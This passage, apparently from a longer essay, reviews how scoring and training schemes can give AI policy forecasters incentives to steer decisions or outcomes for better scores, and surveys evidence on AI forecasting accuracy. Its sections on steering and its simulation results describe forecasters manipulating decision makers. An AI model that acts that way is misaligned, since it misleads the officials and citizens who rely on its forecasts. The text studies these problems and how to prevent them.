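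In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem for a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. They found that no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will report honestly on the best option and let the decision maker choose it.

Markets have a related problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. One market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, and another gives developer B 80 percent. The markets pay traders only for improving the estimate for the developer who is hired. A trader who believes the right figures are 70 and 80 percent can earn nothing if the manager hires B, because B's estimate is already correct. But the trader can raise A's estimate to 70 percent and push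 B's below that, so that the manager hires A and the trader is paid for correcting A's estimate. The trader steers the manager toward the option where the trader has an advantage, which needn't be the more predictable one.

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. If $d_a$ is the chance of choosing option $a$ and $s_a$ the expected score for its forecast, the overall expected score is

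$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a.$$

The forecaster's influence on the choice cancels out. In the example above, an honest forecaster's total is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$, whichever option the minister favors. Calling A hopeless raises the total to $0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59$, which is worse. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

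The decision maker must be willing to take even the worst option occasionally. Making that choice rarer requires larger rewards and penalties, because the score for an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance must be multiplied by a thousand. A health ministry could randomize between two reminder letters, but it couldn't responsibly accept even a small chance of ignoring a deadly epidemic. Chen and colleagues proved that a market can't reward honesty about every option without some randomness of this kind.

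### Paying for results or estimating the truth

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility theorem. They assumed that a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which option the decision maker chooses, and considered all the ways it might influence that choice. No ordinary proper scoring rule ensures honesty in all of these cases, even about the chosen option.

For example, suppose a minister must choose between option C, which has a 90 percent chance of success, and option D, which has a 50 percent chance. The minister rejects C if its forecast is above 85 percent, because that sounds too good to be true. If the forecaster is honest, the minister chooses D and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25. Forecasting 80 percent for C instead gets C chosen and improves the expected score to 0.10 (lower is better). The minister can eventually discover the lie, because C will succeed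 more often than forecast, but lying still improves the forecaster's score.

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions, one of which applies when the decision maker picks the option that looks best according to the forecast. The decision maker then pays the forecaster based on the outcome. If the payment is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a forecaster who is honest about options A and B earns 0.5 on average, while one who calls A hopeless earns 0.1. But a forecaster who says A has a 90 percent chance of success also earns 0.5. To prevent this, the decision maker adds a reward for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option attractive to the forecaster.

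This gives the forecaster a reason to get the best option chosen and to report its chances correctly, but no reason to be accurate about the other options. It also requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome and to know how far apart the options are. For a government choosing between growth and clean air, agreeing on those values may be harder than making the forecast. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the method can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly. An AI trained this way would have a reason to bring about outcomes that the decision maker rates highly, whether or not they are good.

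The other solution is to grade only the forecast's distance from the truth and leave out the event's unpredictability. In the bank example, announcing zero would then have a penalty of 0.04 and announcing 0.4 would have none. Nobody can observe the true chance directly, but it is possible to estimate the penalty from several outcomes. If a forecaster announces $f$ for $n$ similar cases and the event happens in a share $\hat p$ of them, the estimate is

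$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for luck, which would otherwise make even a perfect forecast look wrong. On average, the result equals the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The method needs at least two outcomes for each option, all produced under the same forecast. A school system with thousands of students could use it, but a central bank forecasting whether there will be a recession next year could not, because it has only one outcome. The method also scores all self-consistent forecasts as equally good, so it removes the reward for announcing a bank run but gives the forecaster no reason to avoid one.

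### Competition between forecasters

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others, so that the scores always add up to zero. If the chosen option is easy to predict, every forecaster's accuracy improves equally, so none gains from steering the decision maker toward it.

The decision maker can combine this with an optimistic rule, which takes the highest forecast for each option and picks the option with the best one. Suppose both forecasters give option A no chance. The minister picks B, and both get zero. If one of them instead gives A its true chance of 50 percent, the minister picks A. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 against the other's 0.50, and wins by 0.25 because lower is better. Exaggerating doesn't help either. A forecaster who gives B a 90 percent chance gets it chosen, but loses to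 an honest rival by 0.64.

Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, a zero-sum score can ensure that the decision maker gets the best option and an honest forecast of its results. Forecasts for the other options may still be inaccurate. Among scores that don't favor any particular option, outcome or forecaster, only zero-sum scores can provide this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

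The assumption of shared knowledge matters. Suppose both forecasters know that A has a 50 percent chance of success, but only one knows that B has a 45 percent chance, and the other thinks it is 20 percent. The better-informed forecaster can give B 51 percent and get it chosen. This forecast is off by 6 points and the rival's by 25, so the better-informed forecaster wins by about 0.06, and the minister gets the worse option. Like the trader in the hiring example, a forecaster with private knowledge has a reason to steer the decision. Using two copies of the same AI model should reduce this problem because they know much the same things, though they may also share the same mistakes.

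Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained for accuracy, with credit for their influence on the choice, learned to steer. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their overall accuracy fell and the simulated user's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer, and competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts differed, competition reduced steering faster and further than removing the credit for influence did. The forecasts came from a single model with random parts switched off, so the experiment is only a weak test of what happens when forecasters know different things.

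### Training without credit for influence

Another approach is to ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome during training. Training changes a model in small steps, each meant to improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study steps that treat the outcome as given. For the bank, the slopes of the expected Brier score are

$$\text{with credit for influence: } 0.1, \qquad \text{without it: } 2\,(p - R(p)) = p - 0.4.$$

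If the model gets credit for influencing the outcome, lowering the forecast always improves its score, so training pushes the forecast to zero. Without that credit, training raises forecasts below 0.4 and lowers those above 0.4 until they settle at 0.4, the self-consistent forecast. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, which one the model reaches depends on its starting point and the details of training. This is safer than having the model choose the most predictable one, but it may still end up at a harmful one.

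Ordinary training on recorded outcomes already works this way, but developers can accidentally bring back the incentive. Suppose a company tries several training methods, publishes each model's forecasts and keeps the method with the best record. If one model forecasts 0 for banks like this one and another forecasts 0.4, the company will keep the first. Reinforcement learning, which tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, can have the same effect if people react to each forecast before its outcome is known.

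How a model will behave once its forecasts can influence outcomes is also uncertain. A model trained only on past events scores equally well whether it outputs its actual prediction or whichever forecast would score best. These strategies differ only when the forecast can change the outcome, so the model's training record can't show which one it has learned.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version called consequence-invariant training. The model learns to explain a fixed set of data. Its published forecasts never produce new training signals, and developers don't use the results of those forecasts to select later models. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes a dangerous predictor unlikely, because it would need to make coordinated errors across many questions and nothing in training would reward it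 for them. The argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and part of the system exists only as a list of requirements.

Such a model could still predict the effects of its own forecasts. But developers couldn't use people's reactions to its past advice to improve it, so it would have to learn about such reactions from other evidence. This is a serious drawback for a policy advisor, because how people will react is often the hardest part of the forecast.

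### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest hiding a few forecasts at random. An automatic system scores each hidden forecast once the outcome is known. People read the other forecasts, but the forecaster gets no reward for them. Since only unread forecasts earn a reward, the forecaster can't gain by influencing readers. It does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

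This makes the forecaster honest only about what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. If the bank would then have a 0.2 chance of failing, the forecaster announces 0.2, and publishing that number raises the chance to 0.3. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a correct forecast raised a company's profit by 30 percent, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

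This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. A forecast of how many people an epidemic will kill if nobody heeds the warning serves that purpose, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many beds it will need after people react.

Hiding forecasts is also difficult. If a ministry hides one system's forecast and then asks a second system the same question, the first system may predict what will happen after people read the second's answer. Hiding 1 percent of forecasts yields only one scored forecast per hundred questions, so learning is slow. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast stays hidden. A government would likewise have to test policies whose forecasts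 stay hidden, and so make some important decisions without its advisor.

### Have AI forecasters been shown to steer?

No published work appears to show that a deployed AI forecaster has steered events to improve its score. Hudson's models learned to steer, but in a simulation designed to reward it. That result shows that steering is possible when the incentive exists, but not that deployed forecasters have that incentive or tend to steer.

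Most current training gives a model no incentive to steer outcomes, because it uses questions that have already been resolved, and the model can't change their answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on about 50,000 questions drawn from news reports, with a reward that combines accuracy and the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules in a similar way. Training on resolved questions doesn't guarantee honesty. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that the way reinforcement learning processes a proper score may not preserve the incentive to be honest. This could distort the model's forecasts, but it wouldn't give the model a reason to influence outcomes.

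*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a system called FutureWorld, in which a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet and gets its reward once the outcomes are known. Unlike training on past events, this could reward steering, but only if people see the forecasts in time to act on them.

A forecaster's influence can also improve its accuracy even when it isn't steering anyone. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, after an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice. They saw the prediction after each of five rounds. When the system always predicted two boxes, more people came to take two, and its accuracy rose. The system followed a fixed rule and did not learn during the experiment, so the improvement came entirely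 from people adapting to it.

To show that a forecaster steers outcomes, researchers would need evidence that the reward changed its forecasts. They could train two copies of a model on the same live questions, rewarding only one for its influence on outcomes, and see whether that copy makes more false forecasts that lead to predictable outcomes. A single model's errors wouldn't be enough, because an honest forecaster who misjudges people's reactions can make the same ones. Good behavior today wouldn't rule out steering later, either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that a model may not act on an incentive to change its own data until developers change how they train it.

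## How well can AI systems forecast the effects of policies?

An AI policy advisor can be honest and still forecast poorly, so a government also needs to know how accurate it is. By late 2026, AI systems could predict ordinary events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, about as well as the best human forecasters. They also predicted the results of experiments on economic programs well. There is much less evidence on how well they predict what happens when a government changes its policy rule, which is the case that worried Lucas.

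### Ordinary events

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

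The forecasting site Metaculus holds a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored about −20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer cup still in progress, an AI system was in first place and others held four more of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters such systems.

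Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams tend to be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age. But Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season, and its results also show that AI systems and human forecasters are nearly equally accurate.

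Good Judgment's other objection matters more for policy advice. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for many questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, were almost identical to those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that none reliably beat the price it was given, and neither did the superforecasters. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is rarely a market price for the effect of a policy that a ministry is still considering.

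Many of these questions also concern what a government will do, not what will happen as a result. An AI system that correctly predicts an interest-rate cut may be unable to predict how the cut will affect unemployment. The questions also rarely test how a forecaster's own predictions influence the outcome. In a survey of AI forecasting systems, Xu et al. list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems future research needs to address.

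### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems have been worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested this about a year earlier, and that the AI systems of the time seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions in November 2026. This was an informed guess, because they were still preparing a new test.

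Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister, as the school-closure example showed. Alexander describes a possible remedy, which is to ask for many narrower conditional forecasts and combine them. If $Z$ stands for the circumstances that affect both the policy and the outcome, the causal forecast is

$$E[Y \mid do(A=a)] = \sum_z P(Z=z)\,E[Y \mid A=a, Z=z].$$

In the example, $Z$ is the severity of the outbreak. A severe outbreak leads to 700 admissions with schools closed and 1,000 with them open. A mild outbreak leads to 140 with schools closed and 200 with them open. Half of all outbreaks are severe, so the correct causal forecasts are the averages, 420 admissions with schools closed and 600 with them open.

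With ten yes-or-no circumstances instead of one, there are 1,024 combinations. Few human forecasters would work through them all, but an AI system can do so easily. According to Alexander, at least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

The formula works only if the forecaster chooses the right circumstances to hold fixed. If ministers also react to something the forecaster has left out, such as a shortage of nurses, the forecast will still be biased. Adding more variables can make the forecast worse. If closing schools reduces infections partly by keeping parents at home, a forecaster who holds the number of parents at home fixed will miss that part of the effect.

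To test whether AI systems can make causal forecasts, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, for this purpose. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times from the same point. They can compare the results with the conditional and causal forecasts.

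This should show whether an AI system confuses the two, but it may not show much about the Lucas critique. If the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed instructions, they won't learn to predict what a government will do and change their plans in advance, as parents did once they knew when schools would close.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence on causal forecasts comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave AI models the detailed plans that economists often register before running an experiment, and asked the models to predict the results. The findings first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access.

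AI models also wrote and checked the questions, using only the plans. Each question specified the program, the outcome and the group of people. Most of the original 14,103 questions did not clearly match anything in the published papers, and Vivalt kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers after further checks.

Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome to make results about wages, test scores and purchases comparable. For example, if half the people in a comparison group have a job, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points.

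That was the median error of the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vivalt could test it only on papers released from May 2026 onward, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares the model with two simple alternatives, one from an older collection of studies.

| Method | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
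| Average effect in the other new papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Combining earlier studies of the same program and outcome (older collection) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Many programs have small effects, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also have fairly small errors. The average squared error of that forecast was 0.040, nearly twice Astra's. Some of Astra's error comes from chance in the experiments, since a trial with a few hundred people measures an effect only approximately. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this part, Astra's average squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting no effect.

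Astra was only slightly better than the other recent models on the same questions. On the full set of 1,459 questions, the three models old enough to be tested had average squared errors of 0.032 to 0.040, compared with 0.075 for simply predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so an official could use a range's width to decide which programs most need a trial.

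A model could do well on such a test because it had already seen the results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, gives this as a reason to doubt many claims that AI matches superforecasters, since they rely on questions about past events. Vivalt excluded studies with earlier public findings and asked the models to report any results they remembered. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best. The models' predictions for the remaining papers were still more accurate than the average effect, so a few leaked results can't explain their success.

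The selection of studies is a bigger concern, because all of them had detailed plans and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A minister's two-sentence description of a new program would give an AI system much less information. The paper also compares the models with simple rules rather than human experts, so it can't show how much an official would gain by asking an AI system instead of an economist.

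Vivalt cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues successfully predicted the effects of experiments outside economics by using language models to simulate people's responses. They studied mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science, along with some very large studies that test many treatments at once. Surveys are a limited guide to policy because people's answers can differ from what they do. In the study of election forecasts described earlier, a forecast had no visible effect on whether people said they would vote, but it did affect voting in a game with real money.

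### From a trial to a national policy

A forecast can be right about a trial and wrong about the national policy based on it. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobseekers and 500 vacancies, and training makes a jobseeker one and a half times as likely as an untrained rival to get a given job. If a trial trains 20 people, about 74 percent of them find work, compared with just under 50 percent of the others. An AI system that predicted this 25-point difference would be right about the trial. But if all 1,000 jobseekers were trained and there were still only 500 vacancies, no more people would find work than before.

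But if the government trains all 1,000 people, nobody has an advantage, and 500 still find work. A minister who applied the trial's result to the whole town would wrongly expect 250 more people to find work. This example is extreme because it keeps vacancies fixed. In practice, employers might create jobs if they could find better-trained workers, but the trial doesn't show how many.

People also react differently to a program they expect. The jobseekers in a trial didn't know they would be offered training. Under a permanent program, employers might cut their own training because the government provides it, and some students might leave school earlier. The New Jersey income experiment had a similar weakness because it measured how people behave when they know the payments will end after three years.

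Two of the 39 studies that Vivalt first collected examined policies already in force: school phone bans, and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food assistance. Everyone affected by such a policy can adapt to it. But both studies compared places with and without the policy, and this comparison would miss any effect common to all of them, such as a change in how drinks companies set prices nationwide. The two studies also came from a registry that supplied only 53 of the 1,459 questions. Vivalt's results are therefore strong evidence that AI can predict what a program does to its participants, but weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a general change in policy.

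Forecasts of trials can still help predict what happens when everyone in the town is trained. A structural model of the town requires an estimate of how much training improves one person's chances, and an AI system may be able to supply it before anyone runs a trial. Researchers would then have to use the model to estimate the effect of training everyone.

### Learned models under a new policy rule

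Governments rarely change their policy rules, and when they do, other things usually change too. Researchers therefore test learned models in simulated economies, where they can change only the rule. In Xu's tests, described earlier, several kinds of model made large errors under a new spending rule but much smaller ones when a central bank reacted more strongly to inflation.

Xu also tested three other economies, in which the government raised unemployment benefits, introduced a carbon tax or made it cheaper to start a company. The models' errors were between 3 and 19 times the normal variation in the data. All three policies moved the economy into conditions that weren't in the models' training data. For example, lower startup costs increased the number of companies by about 43 percent. The stricter central bank, by contrast, made the economy vary less.

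Given this pattern, an advisor could distrust a learned model whenever a policy would push the economy outside the range of past data. But the small errors look better than they are. Xu measured them against the variation under the old rule. If a stricter central bank cut that variation in half, an error of 0.2 on Xu's scale would be 0.4 of the remaining variation. Xu also told the models which shocks would hit the economy in the next period, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

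Training on simulated data from many policy rules greatly reduced the large errors, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, the training data covered the range of rules that Xu later tested, so the test was easier than predicting the effects of a policy unlike those in the training data. More varied data didn't always help. In a model of the euro area with 230 variables, it made the simplest predictor about seven times as accurate under the new rule but made the most flexible ones less accurate. Xu attributes this to those models being too small to learn so many economic relationships at once.

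*Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, by the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas, is more hopeful. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on data from a simulated economy of a kind central banks often use, and tested it on versions of that economy that were not in the training data. Over 50 periods, its predictions of output, inflation and interest rates followed the true values closely, missing mainly the size of the most extreme movements. A simple statistical model of the type Lucas criticized had roughly ten times the average squared error.

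The transformer did less well when Gupta and Imas asked how a single shock, such as a surprise change in interest rates, would affect the economy over time. It usually got the initial direction and the rough size of the effect right. But its predictions for later periods swung up and down too much, sometimes changing sign when the true effect did not. A central bank that relied on them might reverse a rate rise to prevent a recession that would not have happened anyway.

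After readers commented, Gupta and Imas added that the transformer had received the numbers describing each economy, as well as its shocks. In another test, it received only the outcomes and still beat a standard statistical method. They concluded that AI makes the Lucas critique less of a practical problem for policies close to those a model has seen, but does not eliminate it.

The engineering students show why learning from several policy rules can help. Let $\rho$ be the share of a change in cost that carries over into the next year. Each extra $1,000 in this year's cost then changes enrollment, in thousands, by

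$$-2 + 1.5\rho.$$

A model trained only under rule A, where $\rho = 0$, learns an effect of $-2$, which is wrong for any other rule. But if its training data includes governments with $\rho$ equal to 0, 0.4 and 0.9, where the effects are $-2$, $-1.4$ and $-0.65$, it can infer that the effect under rule B, where $\rho$ is 0.8, is $-0.8$. It doesn't need a theory of what students expect. Lucas wanted economists to estimate this relationship between behavior and policy rules.

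The best reason for optimism is therefore that an AI system could learn this relationship from the history of many countries, which together have tried far more rules than any single government has. But countries with different rules also differ in other ways, and governments often choose a rule because of problems they already have. For example, a country may adopt strict limits on borrowing because investors no longer trust it, and an AI system could easily mistake the effects of that distrust for effects of the limits.

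Real economic records are too short to give a transformer enough examples to learn from. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a forecasting model trained on a mixture of real data and millions of artificial histories, which came from a structural model fitted to earlier data. The artificial histories contain the structural model's assumptions about how people form expectations. If those assumptions are wrong, a model trained on them will probably repeat the mistake when it forecasts the effects of a new government rule.

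### Simulated citizens

Another approach is to simulate the people who will live under the policy. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to imitate decisions recorded in survey data and placed them in a model of the wider economy. The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9 percent, and one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of the actual figures. Changes in working hours and sudden turning points, such as the start of the pandemic, were harder to predict.

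Simulated households that match past behavior this closely still have the Lucas problem, because they also imitate the expectations behind that behavior. A simulated household trained on the decisions in Lucas's consumption example would spend about $300 of an extra $1,000, even if the government had announced that the payment would continue every year.

Mi and colleagues tested changes in policy in a simulated economy. When the simulated government borrowed more at first, the simulation reproduced some of the short-run effects predicted by an established economic model, including higher consumption and lower investment. This shows that the simulation is partly consistent with that theory, but not that real households would respond the same way. They also had a language model choose tax policies. When it could try them out in the simulation first, output was about 10 percent higher in a year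 with an epidemic shock. This output was also simulated, so a real government would see the gain only if real households reacted to taxes as the simulated ones did.

Language models could also simulate the citizens. They have a clear advantage over simulated households that imitate past data because they can take account of an announcement. A researcher can tell a simulated student that a price cut will last one year, or that it is permanent, and see whether the student's decision changes. In the engineering example, a $1,000 cut should attract 2,000 extra students under rule A and 800 under rule B. If the simulated students respond equally to both, they fail the test, even if their average enrollment matches past data.

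Passing wouldn't be enough, however. Language models have read economics textbooks, so a simulated student might answer as theory predicts rather than as a real student would. Real people may not hear about a new rule for years, and many won't believe that a "permanent" cut is permanent. The results of Ashokkumar and colleagues suggest that simulated answers can predict real ones in surveys, but those experiments mostly showed people a message or a question, not a new policy they had time to learn about.

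A better test would use real policy changes. Before a new tax or benefit rule took effect, researchers could record simulated citizens' predicted responses for the first and third years, then later compare them with what people did. As in Vivalt's study, the models' training data would have to end before the results were known. Each change would provide only one case, or a few if regions adopted it at different times, so learning how reliable the simulations were would take many countries and several years.

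If simulated citizens proved reliable, they could also help with forecasts that people react to directly. A health ministry could show each group of simulated citizens a different forecast of the chance that hospitals will overflow, and estimate how much each forecast would change their behavior. Combined with a model of the disease, these estimates would give a rough response function, which the ministry could use to look for the forecast that remains correct after it is published. Large errors in the simulation would matter, as they did for the forecaster in the earlier hospital example who overestimated how strongly people would react, though small errors might not matter much.

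## How should an AI advisor state a forecast that people will act on?

An advisor whose forecast will influence a decision should usually give a separate forecast for each option. Suppose hospitals will probably overflow unless the government acts, and the government will prevent this only if the announced chance of overflow exceeds one half. No single number could then be correct, but the advisor can correctly state the chance of overflow if the government acts and the chance if it doesn't.

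Suppose the advisor announces a 0.9 chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed without the government's measure and zero chance with it. Ministers use the measure, the hospitals cope, and the forecast for that option is correct. If ministers had done nothing, the other forecast would have been correct. The advisor has to predict only what each option would do, not how ministers will react to the forecast.

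Boeken and colleagues give almost the same example, with social distancing as the measure, and prove a general theorem in 2025. In words, a correct forecast is certain to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the variables it is conditional on. If $F$ is the forecast, $A$ the option and $Y$ the outcome, this means

$$P(Y \mid A, do(F)) = P(Y \mid A).$$

Once you know which option the government chose, learning what the advisor had forecast tells you nothing more about the outcome.

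If the forecast can affect the outcome by another route, a correct forecast may still exist, as it does when the public's response is continuous. But the advisor can't count on it, because for any such route there is some pattern of reactions that makes every forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention a simpler option, which is to forecast only a short time ahead, before any new restrictions could take effect. A team forecasting COVID-19 in Germany and Poland did this, but it doesn't help a minister who has to plan for the whole winter.

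### When a forecast for each option is still wrong

If an advisor gives a forecast for each option, the ministers' reaction no longer affects whether the forecasts are accurate, but the public's reaction to the announcement still can. In the hospital example, suppose the ministry announces an 80 percent chance of overflow "if we take no measures" and then takes none. People's caution still lowers the chance to 32 percent.

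People may also draw conclusions from a policy announcement. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, studied Federal Reserve statements from 1994 to mid-2007 that led markets to expect higher interest rates. Higher rates should raise unemployment and lower inflation, but after these statements professional forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the forecasters thought the Federal Reserve must have seen signs of a strong economy. An advisor who calculated only the effect of the higher rates would have missed this reaction to the announcement.

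One repair is to find the self-consistent forecast for each option, which accounts for how people will respond to hearing it. Another is to add people's behavior to the conditions, for example by forecasting admissions if people cut their social contacts by a fifth. That forecast is more reliable because the virus spreads the same way whatever the ministry has announced. But ministers can't choose how many contacts people have, so they would also need a forecast of contacts.

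A conditional forecast can also fail if it specifies only the government's action, because people respond to the rule behind that action. Suppose the government cuts the cost of an engineering degree by $1,000. The cut might attract 2,000 extra students if they expect it to last a year but only 500 if they expect it to be permanent, so no single enrollment forecast is correct. The advisor should say how long the policy will last, when the government would change it, and what people will have heard about it.

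These details can change the advice as well as the forecast. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* calculated much higher US interest rates for 2006 and 2007 on the assumption that each move came as a surprise. When the calculation instead assumed that the bank announced its path in advance, and treated the best estimates as exact, the resulting path had a different shape and the opposite sign. An advisor who recommended "higher rates" without saying how the bank would introduce them would have left out something essential.

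Finally, the government may choose an option for reasons that also affect the outcome. Alexander gives the example of an election that the Democrats win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president. A forecaster can correctly predict a weaker economy if the Democrats win, even if their victory does the economy no harm.

The school-closure example had the same problem, and it shows how advice can make such a forecast wrong. The conditional forecasts there were 644 admissions with schools closed and 280 with them open. If better advice leads ministers to close schools in every severe outbreak and no mild one, the averages become 700 and 200. Closing schools works as well as before, but the earlier forecasts are now wrong because the advice changed which outbreaks fell into each group.

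The advisor can fix this by including the reason for the choice in the forecast's conditions, which here means giving separate forecasts for severe and mild outbreaks. Those forecasts stay correct however ministers decide. Boeken and colleagues show that their theorem extends to forecasts that take such background facts into account. But the advisor has to know which facts influenced the choice. If it doesn't, it should describe its figures as averages from past decisions and warn ministers not to read them as effects of the choice.

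### Emissions scenarios and interest-rate paths

Human institutions have published conditional forecasts for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, forecasts global temperatures for several possible paths of emissions. In its 2021 assessment, the best estimates of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4°C with the lowest emissions to 4.4°C with the highest. Boeken and colleagues use these scenarios to illustrate conditional forecasts, and the scenarios fit the theorem well because a forecast can affect warming only by changing emissions. If a frightening forecast persuades countries to burn less coal, the world moves to a path with lower emissions, for which the IPCC has already made a forecast.

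The IPCC's scenarios show how much depends on emissions, but no single government chooses the world's emissions. A government can choose a policy such as a carbon tax, and the forecast leaves out how companies and other governments would respond to it, which is the part of the problem the Lucas critique addresses. The IPCC also gave no probabilities for the different emissions paths, so a city deciding how high to build a sea wall has to estimate them itself.

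An AI advisor faces the same trade-off. A forecast is more reliable if it is conditioned on something close to the outcome, like emissions or social contacts, and more useful if it is conditioned on something close to the decision, like a tax or a school closure. The advisor can give ministers two forecasts, one of social contacts under each policy and one of hospital admissions at each level of contact. If the overall prediction fails, officials can see which of the two was wrong.

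Central banks condition their forecasts on interest rates, and some assume a single path. The Bank of England, for example, has published inflation forecasts that assume interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. If forecast inflation misses the bank's target, readers can infer that the bank will probably depart from that path, but not which path it would choose instead.

At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, policymakers each forecast growth, unemployment and inflation four times a year, assuming that interest rates follow the path they personally consider appropriate. The Fed also publishes an anonymous "dot plot" of those rates. In June 2026, nine of the 18 policymakers who took part expected to raise rates by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. The plot makes this disagreement easy to see, but as Saphir (2026) points out in *Fed chief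 Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, it doesn't show how each policymaker's view of jobs and inflation affects their view of rates.

Forecasts that don't state the interest rates they assume can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose one policymaker thinks inflation will fall to 2 percent with interest rates at 3.5 percent, and another thinks this would take rates of 5 percent. Both forecast 2 percent inflation, although they disagree about what inflation would be at any given interest rate. An AI advisor can avoid this problem by making every forecast for the same few interest rate paths. If several AI systems or human experts contribute, they should all use those paths.

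The dots also don't show how confident the policymakers are. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Kevin Warsh, the bank's new chairman, explains that his colleagues had submitted the path they thought more likely than their other scenarios. That path may still be less likely than not, so one with a 30 percent chance looks the same as one with an 80 percent chance.

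### Forward guidance as forecast or promise

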